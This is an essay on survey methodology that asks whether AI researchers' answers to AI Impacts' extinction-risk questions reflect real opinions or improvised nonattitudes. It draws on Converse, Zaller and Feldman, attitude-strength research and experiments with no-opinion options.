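# How to tell whether AI researchers hold real opinions about existential risk

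## What AI researchers have been asked, and why their answers may not be opinions

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked people who publish work on AI how likely they think it is that AI will cause human extinction or something about as bad. The median answer has usually been 5%. The 2023 result made news around the world, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the headlines as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

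Many of the researchers may have had no view on the matter before AI Impacts wrote to them, though those headlines imply that they did. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that nobody can identify these answers once they are added to the rest. The danger is usually called *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. It is an odd thing to have an opinion about, because nothing like it has ever happened and a person can spend a career making image classifiers more accurate without having to consider it.

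### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 results are the newest published. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists the 2024 results as coming soon, but they had not appeared by early December 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the main account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A journal published it in October 2025, two years after the 2023 survey.

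For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote individually to everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR), around 20,000 people. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents got $50. Of those who received the invitation, 2,778 people (15%) took part, and 95% of participants finished. The 2022 survey drew 738 people from NeurIPS and ICML alone, a response rate of 17%.

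The 15% response rate is above the roughly 10% one would expect for a mailing of this size, based on an analysis of 199 surveys that AI Impacts cites. It matters more whether the 15% who responded differ from the 85% who didn't, because self-selection can distort answers to this sort of question. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put a slightly adapted version of one ESPAI question to their audience, who had chosen to come and hear about AI risk, the median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts kept its invitation vague and offered payment to try to avoid attracting a similarly self-selected group.

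AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different questions, and different versions of the same question, to keep the survey short and to test how much wording matters. No respondent saw the whole questionnaire, but everyone who completed the survey got two questions that mentioned extinction.

One of these questions went to all respondents. They first had to assume that *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), ESPAI's term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other question had three versions. About half the respondents received the most general version, and about a quarter received each of the others. The table gives the 2023 results from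 Grace and colleagues.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, once it exists, having an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" effect | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future progress in AI leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
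| Future AI advances causing extinction or such disempowerment "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The last three rows cover disempowerment as well as death, so a median of 5% is not a 5% chance that everybody dies. AI Impacts itself says it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that several respondents wrote in other disasters. The first row's estimate is conditional on somebody eventually building HLMI, while the other three are not.

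The median can also differ from the *mean*, the ordinary average. For the general extinction question in the second row, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. To see how that can happen, suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63%. The median is 5%, because two answers lie below it and two above, while the 63% answer pulls the mean up to 81 divided by 5, or 16.2%. So "researchers think there is a 5% chance" means that about half of them gave 5% or more and about half gave 5% or less, and it leaves out that some gave far higher numbers.

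The medians in AI Impacts' surveys have barely moved over the years. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% all three times. The two extinction questions also asked in 2022 had medians of 5% and 10% in both years. But between 2022 and 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey of this population by a different team, in which 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median of 2%.

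### Answers without opinions

A *nonattitude* is an answer to a survey question from someone who had no opinion on the matter before being asked. Suppose a pollster calls a man to ask whether the council should replace the town's water meters with ones that send in their readings by radio. He has never thought about water meters, but the caller is polite and the question sounds as if it has an answer, so he says yes because radio sounds modern. A month later he might tell another caller no because new meters sound expensive. He isn't lying either time, but he is making up an answer on the spot. The pollster would record his answer in the same way as one from a woman who has campaigned about the meters for ten years.

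Percentages can't show whether people's answers are real opinions. Suppose a pollster asks about the meters in two towns of 1,000 people. In the first, everybody has followed the argument, and 600 are in favour and 400 against. In the second, 200 people are firmly in favour, and the other 800 have no view and answer as if tossing a coin, so about 400 say yes and 400 say no. The result in both towns is about 60% in favour. If the pollster asks again a month later, the result is still about 60% in both, even though some 400 people in the second town have changed their answer. A stable total therefore doesn't prove that opinions are stable. The political scientist Philip Converse made this problem famous in the 1960s by interviewing the same Americans repeatedly.

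Somebody who has never considered whether AI could end humanity may think "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" and then improvise a number that fits, such as 5% or 10%. If most respondents did that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median could easily be 5% each time. The published medians fit that explanation, but they are also what we might see if most of the field had thought the matter through and settled on a low but worrying probability.

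Some AI researchers clearly have a view rather than a nonattitude. In September 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reported that the researcher had publicly given this estimate for the next decade. But if this person entered 10 in ESPAI, the answer would look the same as a 10 from a colleague who had first seen the question half a minute earlier.

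### How surveys can tell the difference

To separate real opinions from other answers, researchers need more than survey totals. They have a few standard methods, each with its own terms.

A *cross-section* is a survey that questions a fresh sample once. A *panel* is a group of people questioned repeatedly, in rounds called *waves*. Only a panel would have exposed the second town, because it records that the same man said yes in March and no in April. The published ESPAI results are a series of cross-sections. For each survey, AI Impacts invited researchers who had recently published papers, and Grace and her co-authors compared one year's totals with another's.

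Another ESPAI question shows the limits of that comparison. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic, and 35% chose somewhat or much slower progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. A sizeable part of the field may well have changed its mind in those three years, given how far AI advanced. But different people answered differently worded questions, so the two surveys cannot settle whether that happened. If many respondents had no settled view in either year, the wording alone could account for much of the gap.

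In a *split-ballot experiment*, researchers randomly assign respondents different versions of a question. Because the assignment is random, any large difference between the answers must come from the wording. ESPAI does this routinely, as with its three extinction questions, though those differ in substance as well as phrasing. When a trivial change of wording shifts the answers a lot, many respondents probably had no firm opinion. Stable answers are weaker evidence of firm opinions, because people without opinions may improvise similar responses to each version.

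The simplest device is a *no-opinion option*, an answer such as "don't know" or "I have no view" listed with the other answers. It would have let the man on the telephone say he had no opinion without embarrassment. Respondents can always leave a question blank, but doing so feels like a failure to cooperate, and on average 96% of ESPAI respondents who saw an ordinary question answered it.

### The dispute over ESPAI

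Katja Grace, who leads the survey, and her co-authors conclude that concern about extinction-level outcomes is widespread among AI researchers. They base this on the agreement between answers. Four differently worded questions, three of them put to separate random groups, all produced medians of 5% or 10%, as did the earlier surveys. AI Impacts reports that in 2023 the median was at least 5% among respondents with first degrees from the United States, from Europe and from Asia, and among those in industry and in universities. Grace also disputes the suggestion that respondents enter 5% when they mean some minuscule number, arguing that anyone whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1.

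Most of this evidence is good evidence against the objection that people already alarmed about AI were overrepresented in the survey, but it does much less to rule out nonattitudes. The most telling finding is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as everybody else. AI Impacts correctly takes this as proof that committed worriers did not create the headline figure. But it also means that people who reported barely thinking about the subject produced the same figure by themselves. Grace and her co-authors acknowledge other weaknesses, warning that the predictions are often inconsistent. The median they report for loss of control (10%) is higher than the one for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind (5%), which is hard to reconcile with settled views, since losing control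 is only one of the ways AI could do such harm.

The critics think the questions create the concern that AI Impacts then reports. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questionnaire and declined to fill it in. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that somebody will build HLMI. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because the questions ask about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Several critics also noted that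 AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that focuses heavily on AI risk.

Some of these complaints are stronger than others. Dietterich's objection to the HLMI assumption applies only to the "extremely bad" question, and the three extinction questions, which don't make that assumption, got similar answers. If junior researchers did reply more often, it made little difference, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority hardly affected the answers. The more serious charge, that the questions create concern, is a claim about nonattitudes. A researcher already convinced that the risk is one in a million will say so even if the question is leading. Only someone without a firm view can get one, or seem to have one, because of the questionnaire. Dietterich comes close to saying this when he doubts that most respondents carry out "a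 careful risk analysis" before they answer.

Grace regards the survey's numbers as rough guesses. She says they are worth collecting because people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and the survey shows that this is false. An inaccurate guess can still be evidence of worry if it is the respondent's own, but a 5% that someone made up to get past a question is not.

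## Deciding what would count as a real opinion

Suppose a researcher puts the existential risk from AI at 5% in May and 10% in June. She may have held the same view throughout and struggled to turn it into a number, or she may have had no view either time. She may have had different things on her mind on the two days, or believed all along that the chance was somewhere between 2% and 15%. Survey researchers have developed each of these explanations into a general account of how people answer questions, and they still disagree about which one fits most people. Anyone testing for real opinions has to take a position on this first, because the line between a real opinion and a made-up one is different in each account.

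### Four accounts of a survey answer

On the *measurement-error* account, people have fixed opinions that their answers reflect imperfectly. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that most people's "true attitudes" hardly change and that their answers vary because survey questions are vague. This could apply to ESPAI, because a researcher with a settled view about extinction could still hesitate each time over what counts as "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". But the account has to attribute a lot of variation to error. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), the political scientists Zaller and Feldman point out that error typically makes up half or more of the variation in people's answers, and that the account's proponents can say little about what it consists of. They suspect that "error" is mostly another name for unexplained variation.

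On Converse's *nonattitude* account, people without an opinion pick an answer more or less at random. In a 1980 American panel, people answered the same questions about relations with Russia and government services in January and June. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Converse meant this extreme claim to apply only to very abstract issues. Existential risk from AI is about as abstract as issues get, so the account is more plausible here than for school funding. The randomness doesn't carry over as well, though, because people who improvise a percentage rarely choose a number like 83.

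On the *imprecise-probability* account, a belief can fit a whole range of probabilities, and somebody who has to give a single number picks one from the range. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Precise or imprecise probabilities?*, asked older Americans without dementia how likely they were to develop it and to need long-term care, and let them answer with a range. Nearly half held imprecise probabilities. If so many people can't settle on one number for a common illness, it would be odd if most AI researchers could do so for an event without precedent. On this account, the researcher who said 5% in May and 10% in June was faithfully reporting the same belief, "2% to 15%", both times.

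### Zaller and Feldman's theory

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman thought Converse and Achen had both wrongly assumed that a person who has an opinion on an issue has a single, stable one, and proposed that people instead have *considerations*, which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue or the other.

The theory has three axioms. The ambivalence axiom is that most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. The response axiom is that people answer a question by averaging over the considerations on their minds at that moment. The accessibility axiom is that considerations come to mind partly by chance, and those a person has thought about recently are more likely to come up.

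Suppose 80% of a woman's considerations on an issue favour one side. If she answers based on the first one that comes to mind, she will take that side 80% of the time, and her answers in two interviews will match only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If she averages over three considerations drawn at random, she will take that side about 90% of the time, and her answers will match about 81% of the time. So people who bring more considerations to mind should give steadier answers, even when the balance of their considerations is the same.

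Zaller and Feldman tested the theory on a 1987 panel. Interviewers asked 457 Americans about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans in May, and asked 360 of them again in June. A randomly chosen half answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half had to talk about the question's key phrases before answering. Coders marked which side each remark favoured. About 75% of those who talked first showed at least some conflict on each issue across the two interviews, compared with 36% to 48% of those who explained themselves afterwards.

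One respondent, a teacher, emphatically favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. Neither interview alone showed any sign of doubt, which was typical. Conflicting remarks within one interview barely predicted whether a person's answer would change, but conflicting remarks across both interviews did. Among people who explained their answers afterwards, those whose remarks all pointed the same way repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue, while those with evenly balanced remarks did so 50% to 59% of the time. The balanced groups had only 7 to 11 people each, so their figures are rough. A single survey of AI researchers could miss the same kind of change. A researcher who confidently puts existential risk at 5%, with a good reason,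 may a month later put it at 20% just as confidently, with a different good reason.

Zaller and Feldman list 17 findings that they say their theory explains, but other researchers had already established many of them, so the theory had less chance to fail than it would have had with 17 new predictions. If people answer from whatever comes to mind, as the theory holds, making them think first should produce more reliable answers. It didn't, and among the less politically aware, those who had to think first gave less stable answers. Zaller and Feldman blame this partly on a flaw in the design, since only the half of respondents who explained their answers afterwards could say that they had no interest in the issue. Zaller later acknowledged that the theory overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape. A researcher whose colleagues often ask for her estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe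 probably remembers her number and repeats it instead of sampling considerations.

Zaller and Feldman studied choices between two sides rather than percentages, but their account seems to extend naturally to percentages, with considerations pushing a number up or down. An AI researcher may believe both that companies deploy systems they don't understand and that nobody has described a convincing way for software to kill everyone. Her estimate of the risk will depend on which of these she has been thinking about.

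Whether such an answer counts as a real opinion depends on how we define one. Zaller and Feldman think it can count, because the considerations behind it are real even when the answer is unstable. That seems right as long as the questionnaire didn't supply all the considerations. A workable standard is that someone has an opinion if, before being asked, she had thoughts on the matter that leaned consistently enough for her to give a similar answer on another day. She needn't have had a number in mind.

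### The marks of a strong opinion

Psychologists have studied a similar problem under the name *attitude strength*. The standard definition, which Miller and Peterson (2004) quote in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*, comes from Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty, who wrote in 1995 that strong attitudes have "durability and impactfulness". Such attitudes last, resist attempts to change them, affect how people take in information, and guide behaviour. In this literature, an attitude is an evaluation, such as liking a politician. An estimate of the probability of extinction is instead a belief about the world, so these criteria need some adjusting before anyone applies them to AI researchers.

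**A real opinion about risk should stay the same as long as nothing relevant has changed.** Someone who still likes a politician after a scandal has a strong attitude, but someone who keeps putting the risk at 5% whatever happens in AI is a bad forecaster.

**It resists irrelevant changes of wording.** In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, the share of Americans willing to let communist reporters into the United States rose from 37% to 73% when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. But this kind of sensitivity doesn't show that people have no opinion, because they may have thought about the issue a great deal and be torn. In another study that Zaller and Feldman cite, question order affected only people who had mixed feelings about an issue they considered very important. Their answers shifted by an average of 19 percentage points.

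**A real opinion fits the person's other beliefs.** In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) compared the same Americans' views on four economic issues in 1972 and 1976. The correlation between the two years was 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement) among people who could correctly place the presidential candidates relative to each other on all four issues, and 0.36 among those who couldn't do so on any. AI researchers have no parties to show them which views go together, but their probabilities still have to be consistent. Someone with settled views wouldn't give an AI catastrophe within 100 years higher odds than one at any time.

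**A real opinion rests on reasons.** In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, an early draft of their work, Zaller and Feldman (1987) counted how often people gave the same reasons a month apart. On each of the three issues, everyone who repeated several reasons also gave the same answer to the policy question both times, compared with 73% to 89% of those who repeated none. But the groups that repeated several reasons had only 11 to 13 people each, and repeating reasons made little difference among people who had to talk before answering.

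**A real opinion shows in conduct.** Miller and Peterson report that people who consider an issue important to them personally write to politicians, give money and go to meetings about it. People who merely consider it important for the country are no more likely than others to do these things. So a researcher who agrees that AI risk is a serious problem for humanity may never act on it. Conduct is also a poor test for researchers who think the risk is tiny. Someone who has concluded after years of thought that the chance is one in a million would reasonably carry on as before, just like someone who has never considered it.

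These marks don't reliably go together, so they can't simply be added up into one score. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, argue that attitude strength is only an umbrella term for several different things. They describe research in which certainty about policy views and the importance people gave those views both predicted who said they would vote, but only importance predicted who did. Siev and Petty (2026), in *Attitude strength and consumer behavior*, note that the usual link between certainty and an attitude's impact sometimes reverses.

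Miller and Peterson describe a comparison in which people's ratings of their own knowledge, ambivalence and speed of recall were virtually uncorrelated with direct measures of each. ESPAI respondents rated how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and such ratings may be a poor measure of what they know. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of the field since Krosnick and Petty's book, recommends using both self-ratings and direct measures. For existential risk, it makes sense to give most weight to whether an answer stays stable over time and whether it rests on reasons, and least to conduct.

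### Existence, precision and accuracy

People who argue about ESPAI often confuse three questions: whether a respondent has an opinion, how precise it is, and whether it is accurate. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 5%. A researcher who types 5 just to get to the next page has given an accurate answer without having an opinion, while a colleague who has argued for 0% for twenty years has an inaccurate opinion.

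A real opinion can also be imprecise. A researcher may think an existential catastrophe from AI is unlikely, but far more likely than anyone would accept from a nuclear power station. That is a real view, even though it fits a probability of 1% as well as 10%.

Nobody can check the accuracy of these answers. If a weather forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain on a thousand days, we can check whether it rains on about fifty of them. Humanity has only one future, and if we survive, that outcome will fit a 5% estimate nearly as well as a 0.1% estimate. Survey methods can establish whether researchers have opinions and, to some extent, how precise those opinions are. Grace's defence that ESPAI collects rough guesses concedes a lack of precision and accuracy, but leaves open whether respondents had a view. Dietterich doubts that respondents make a careful risk analysis, which is a good reason to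 distrust their numbers but a weaker reason to think they have no opinion, since people hold plenty of firm opinions without one.

### Four invented researchers

A vision researcher says 5% but had never thought about the question before the survey. By the standard above she has no opinion, even if 5% is correct. She may know relevant facts, such as how easily her own models break, but she had never connected them with human survival, so she had not treated them as evidence either way. She is the hardest of the four to detect, because if she improvises the same way next year she will say 5% again.

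A roboticist says 50%, meaning "no idea", which is a well-documented habit. Fischhoff (1999) found a surplus of 50s when people estimated the chances of unlikely events such as dying from breast cancer, and the surplus disappeared when respondents saw a scale with explicit options. *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) traces the extra 50s to the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty". *What can we learn from the fifties?*, an analysis of what people expected from shares between 1999 and 2001, estimates that at least 65% of the 50s carried no information. The roboticist's answer isn't a probability, and it distorts the results more than the vision researcher's does. If ten people in a hundred answer like this and the other ninety say 5%, the mean rises from 5% to 9.5% while the median stays at 5%.

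A language-model engineer says 5% one year and 20% the next, after a year of rapid AI progress. She may be the most thoughtful of the four, though a pollster who only counts changed answers would take her for someone without an opinion. Going from 5% to 20% means going from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, she must think that what she saw that year was almost five times (19/4) as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. That is a strong claim, and if her opinion is real, she should be able to name the evidence. Her related beliefs, such as when HLMI will arrive, should probably have moved too. If she can't explain the change and is back at 5% a year later, it was probably noise.

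A statistician firmly holds that the probability of extinction caused by machines is too imprecise to state as a number, because nobody has any data on such extinctions. He has held this view for years, argues for it in seminars and declines to give estimates, so it is an opinion by every mark above. If a survey asks him for a percentage, he will leave the box blank or type something to be helpful, and neither response records his view. A "don't know" option would do little better, because the roboticist might tick it too and their answers would look the same.

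### What each account predicts

The table compares the four accounts on the tests researchers can use. The last column lists the accounts that each test cannot tell apart on its own.

| Test | Fixed opinion with measurement error | Nonattitude | Answer assembled from considerations | Imprecise probability | Cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a no-opinion option | Few choose it | Many choose it | Some choose it, mostly those with few considerations | Few choose it, unless "don't know" is the only way to avoid a single number | Fixed opinion and imprecise probability |
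| Check prior thought, knowledge and conduct | Prior thought, and conduct that fits the answer | Little prior thought, and conduct unrelated to the answer | Real thoughts that point both ways, and conduct that fits loosely | Prior thought, and conduct that fits the range | Fixed opinion and imprecise probability |
| Change irrelevant wording | Little shift | Large shift, or none if both versions prompt the same guess | Shift if the wording brings new considerations to mind | Shift within the range | Nonattitude, assembled answer and imprecise probability |
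| Ask for a range | Narrow range | Very wide or improvised range | Range that depends on what comes to mind | Wide range that the person can explain | Assembled answer and imprecise probability |
| Ask again later | Scatter around a fixed value | No lasting link between answers, or the same guess again | Scatter around a steady tendency, widest among the ambivalent | Scatter within a steady range | Fixed opinion, assembled answer and imprecise probability; also nonattitude if people repeat a guess |

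Repeating the question is the most famous of these tests, but by itself it distinguishes between the fewest explanations. Zaller and Feldman's theory implies that a person's answers will fluctuate around a stable tendency. Researchers who attribute the fluctuation to measurement error had already found this pattern and taken it as support for their view. Freeder and his co-authors call this *observational equivalence*, meaning that two different causes produce the same data.

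Freeder and colleagues test whether unstable answers come from vague questions or from the opinions themselves by looking at whose answers are unstable. If vague questions are the cause, everyone's answers should be about equally unstable. If the opinions are the cause, people who know the subject should give steadier answers. Earlier researchers had tried this using general political knowledge and got mixed results. In the 1972–76 panel, the correlation between people's views in the two years rose only from 0.57 among the least informed fifth to 0.67 among the best informed. When Freeder and colleagues instead measured knowledge of where the candidates stood on the issues in question, the gap was far larger, from 0.36 to 0.88. They conclude that much of the instability is in the opinions themselves, and that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

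For AI researchers, a long publication record is probably like general political knowledge. It shows that someone knows a lot about AI, but familiarity with the arguments about extinction should better predict stable answers about it. However, Freeder and his co-authors found stable views mainly among people who agreed with their own party, and some of those people may simply have adopted its positions. An AI researcher could likewise adopt the prevailing view in her laboratory and repeat it for years. She would have an opinion by the standard above, but a survey that counted her and ten like-minded colleagues would not have collected eleven independent judgements.

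To tell an assembled answer from an imprecise probability, a study has to combine two of the tests by asking for a range and then asking for it again later. Someone whose imprecise probability is 2% to 15% should give roughly that range both times, while someone who assembles a range from whatever is on her mind may say "1% to 5%" in May and "10% to 30%" in June.

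## Offering researchers a way to say they have no opinion

A box marked "I have no view" is among the oldest remedies for nonattitudes, and it needs only one survey wave, whereas asking the same people for a range twice needs two. ESPAI's extinction questions don't have such a box. AI Impacts could easily have added one, but it isn't obvious that it should have, because some well-known survey methodologists think these boxes screen out more real opinions than false ones.

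### Ways of letting people off

Surveys usually don't offer a "no opinion" option. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, leaves "don't know" off its attitude questions when people fill in the form themselves, and lets them skip a question instead. The argument is that many people lean one way without having worked out a position, and a little pressure gets them to reveal it. Leaving the option out also keeps people who would have chosen it in the sample.

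The alternative is to list "don't know" or "not sure" with the other answers, which tells people that it is acceptable to have no opinion. Telephone interviewers sometimes do something in between and accept a "don't know" that they never offered. Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2025) for its 2024 survey of American adults about AI uses both forms. On some questions, Pew told interviewers not to read out "Don't know". On others, it ended the list with "Or are you not sure?" Pew counted the "not sure" answers separately where it offered that option, but on the other questions it grouped volunteered "don't know" answers with refusals as "no answer", according to Pew Research Center's *Topline* (2025).

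An interviewer can go further with a filter question, asking first "Do you have an opinion on this?" and putting the main question only to those who say yes. People then have to decide whether they have a view before they see a list of answers that might suggest one. Asking whether they have thought much about the issue makes the filter stricter.

The fourth approach is to offer a separate option for each reason for not answering. The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers did this in their surveys of other philosophers, who could reply that they were undecided, that they didn't know the issue well enough, or that the question was too unclear to answer. This suits experts because it separates the vision researcher, who would tick "not familiar enough", from the statistician, who would tick "badly posed question". A single "don't know" box would put them in the same group.

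A single "don't know" box also includes people who have thought a lot and are torn. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which Bao and colleagues classed 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists as ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21.2% of the general public. An ambivalent scientist who ticks "don't know" on a question about AI's overall effect does so for nearly the opposite reason to someone who has never considered it.

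### Opinions on laws that don't exist

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran the classic split-ballot experiments on filters in American surveys in the 1970s and collected them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one, half the sample was asked to agree or disagree that Russia's leaders were basically trying to get along with America. Interviewers told the other half that not everyone has an opinion on such things, and asked whether they had one before asking what it was. Without the filter, 50% agreed, 35% disagreed and 15% volunteered that they had no opinion. With it, 39% agreed, 23% disagreed and 38% had no opinion.

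More than a fifth of the sample, then, would give an opinion on one form but not the other. Schuman and Presser called these people *floaters*. We can't identify individual floaters, because each person heard only one version. Among people who took a side, though, the split was similar, with 59% agreeing on the first form and 63% on the filtered one, so both forms showed the same side ahead.

The same researchers asked about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a real proposal that almost nobody had heard of. About 30% of people gave an opinion on it when interviewers didn't offer the option of having no opinion, and about 10% did when they offered it. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which never existed. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer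 did when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

The Washington Post repeated the experiment in 1995, and this time 43% took a side, with 24% for repealing the Act and 19% against. In Britain, Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith asked about invented policy issues for *Fictitious Issues Revisited* (2010), and again a significant minority gave opinions. The American researchers had found made-up opinions mostly among the less educated. Sturgis and Smith found them more often among people who said they were interested in politics, especially when the question about interest came first. People who have just told an interviewer that they follow politics seem to feel they should have an opinion. AI researchers who are surveyed because they are AI researchers are in much the same position.

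These answers are based on guesses about what the question means. Schuman and Presser found that people who had never heard of the Monetary Control Bill took it for a measure against inflation and answered on that basis. Sturgis and Smith think their respondents also guessed what the question was about and answered accordingly. This is closer to Zaller and Feldman's theory than to Converse's view that such people answer at random, and it is probably how the vision researcher arrived at her 5%.

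A survey could test how readily AI researchers make up opinions by asking them to rate an invented proposal, say the "Lindqvist protocol" for containing advanced AI. I wouldn't put much weight on the result. Anyone who rates the protocol has made up an opinion, but extinction is a less obscure subject, and a person can hold a view about it without having read any of the literature. The trick would also annoy people whose cooperation a panel needs later.

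### The case against the option

Jon Krosnick, who helped to define attitude strength, has made the main argument against no-opinion options. To answer a survey question properly, people have to interpret it, search their memory, weigh what they find and turn it into one of the listed answers. Many *satisfice*, meaning they save effort by giving a merely acceptable answer, and "don't know" is the easiest one to give. On this view, much of what Schuman and Presser's filters removed was real opinion that people couldn't be bothered to work out.

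Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested the effect of offering a no-opinion option in nine experiments across three household surveys. The option was most attractive to people with the least education, people who answered privately instead of aloud, and people who put little effort into the survey. It was also more popular on later questions. If the option removed people who were making up answers, the remaining answers should have been more consistent when interviewers asked again, and should have responded more sensibly when the question changed in a way that mattered. Neither happened, and the answers added by leaving the option out were about as good as the rest.

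This is strong evidence about whether offering the option gets pollsters better data, which is the question Krosnick's team asked. The resulting advice became standard, and many survey organisations still follow it. The finding is weaker evidence that nonattitudes are rare. Converse's interviewers told people that they didn't expect everyone to have an opinion on every issue, and the answers were still unstable. If many people without opinions don't choose the option, offering it won't improve the average quality of the remaining answers, however many such people there are.

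AI researchers are about as educated as any group, so the findings suggest they would be less inclined to use the option as a shortcut. But they answer ESPAI privately on the web, and the three-version extinction question comes at the end of the questionnaire. These are two of the conditions that made the option attractive in 2002.

### A newer experiment on the web

Krosnick's experiments used face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990. Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), ran a new test online with 4,810 Americans from a commercial panel, matched to the adult population on age, gender and ethnicity. Respondents could support or oppose each of eight policies, or skip the question. A random half also saw "don't know" at the bottom of each list of answers.

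People who weren't offered a "don't know" option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions (0.05%). Those who were offered it declined to give an opinion on 2,868 of 19,240 (15%). On six of the policies, about 6% to 13% declined, compared with 20% on capital gains tax and 38.5% on the estate tax, which few people understand. The people who knew least about politics used the option about twice as often as those who knew most.

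If people use "don't know" to avoid work, taking them out should leave the balance of opinion where it was. If they have no opinion and would otherwise guess, taking them out should move the balance away from an even split, and the people who remain should be surer of their answers. The remaining people were surer, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax, but the balance moved by only about 1 percentage point on average, which could easily be chance.

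Opinion shifted more among the least informed. Without a no-opinion option, they split almost evenly over whether to keep the estate tax. With it, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. The best informed barely moved. Elkjær and Wlezien found this sort of pattern on only five of the eight policies, so it is no more than suggestive. Their result on confidence is also less decisive than they suggest. People with weak opinions who want to save effort are probably unsure too, so when they choose the no-opinion option, the average confidence of the rest goes up whichever theory is right.

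The people who tick "don't know" probably include both those who have no opinion and those who have one but are taking a shortcut, in proportions that depend on the subject. Nearly everybody has a view on abortion, so a "don't know" there is often a shortcut. On the estate tax, it usually means the respondent doesn't know. After researchers asked about the estate tax a second time without that option, one respondent wrote in to complain, "I did not change from not knowing to knowing the answer".

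Asking people how sure they are is not a good substitute for offering a "don't know" option. On average, 91% of those who gave an opinion said they were fairly or extremely sure of it. The figure was still 79% on the estate tax, where more than a third of the people offered "don't know" chose it.

Groeneman (2011) says in *Some Reflections on "Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls"* that pollsters can leave out the no-opinion option if they can reasonably expect nearly everyone in the sample to have a view already. Nearly all AI researchers plausibly have a view on the quality of peer review, but it is much less plausible that they have one on the probability of human extinction. Most ESPAI respondents report having given little thought to the wider subject.

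### What ESPAI's response rates measure

ESPAI respondents could skip all but one of the questions, but they rarely did. The average response rate for a question was 96%, and the lowest was 90.3%, for a question about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher. AI Impacts concludes that there is little *item non-response bias*, which arises when the people who skip a question would have answered it differently from those who don't.

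Grace is right that missing answers can't have created the headline median of 5%. She takes the worst case, in which the least worried 5% dropped out before the final extinction question and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped it. The true median would then be what now looks like the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

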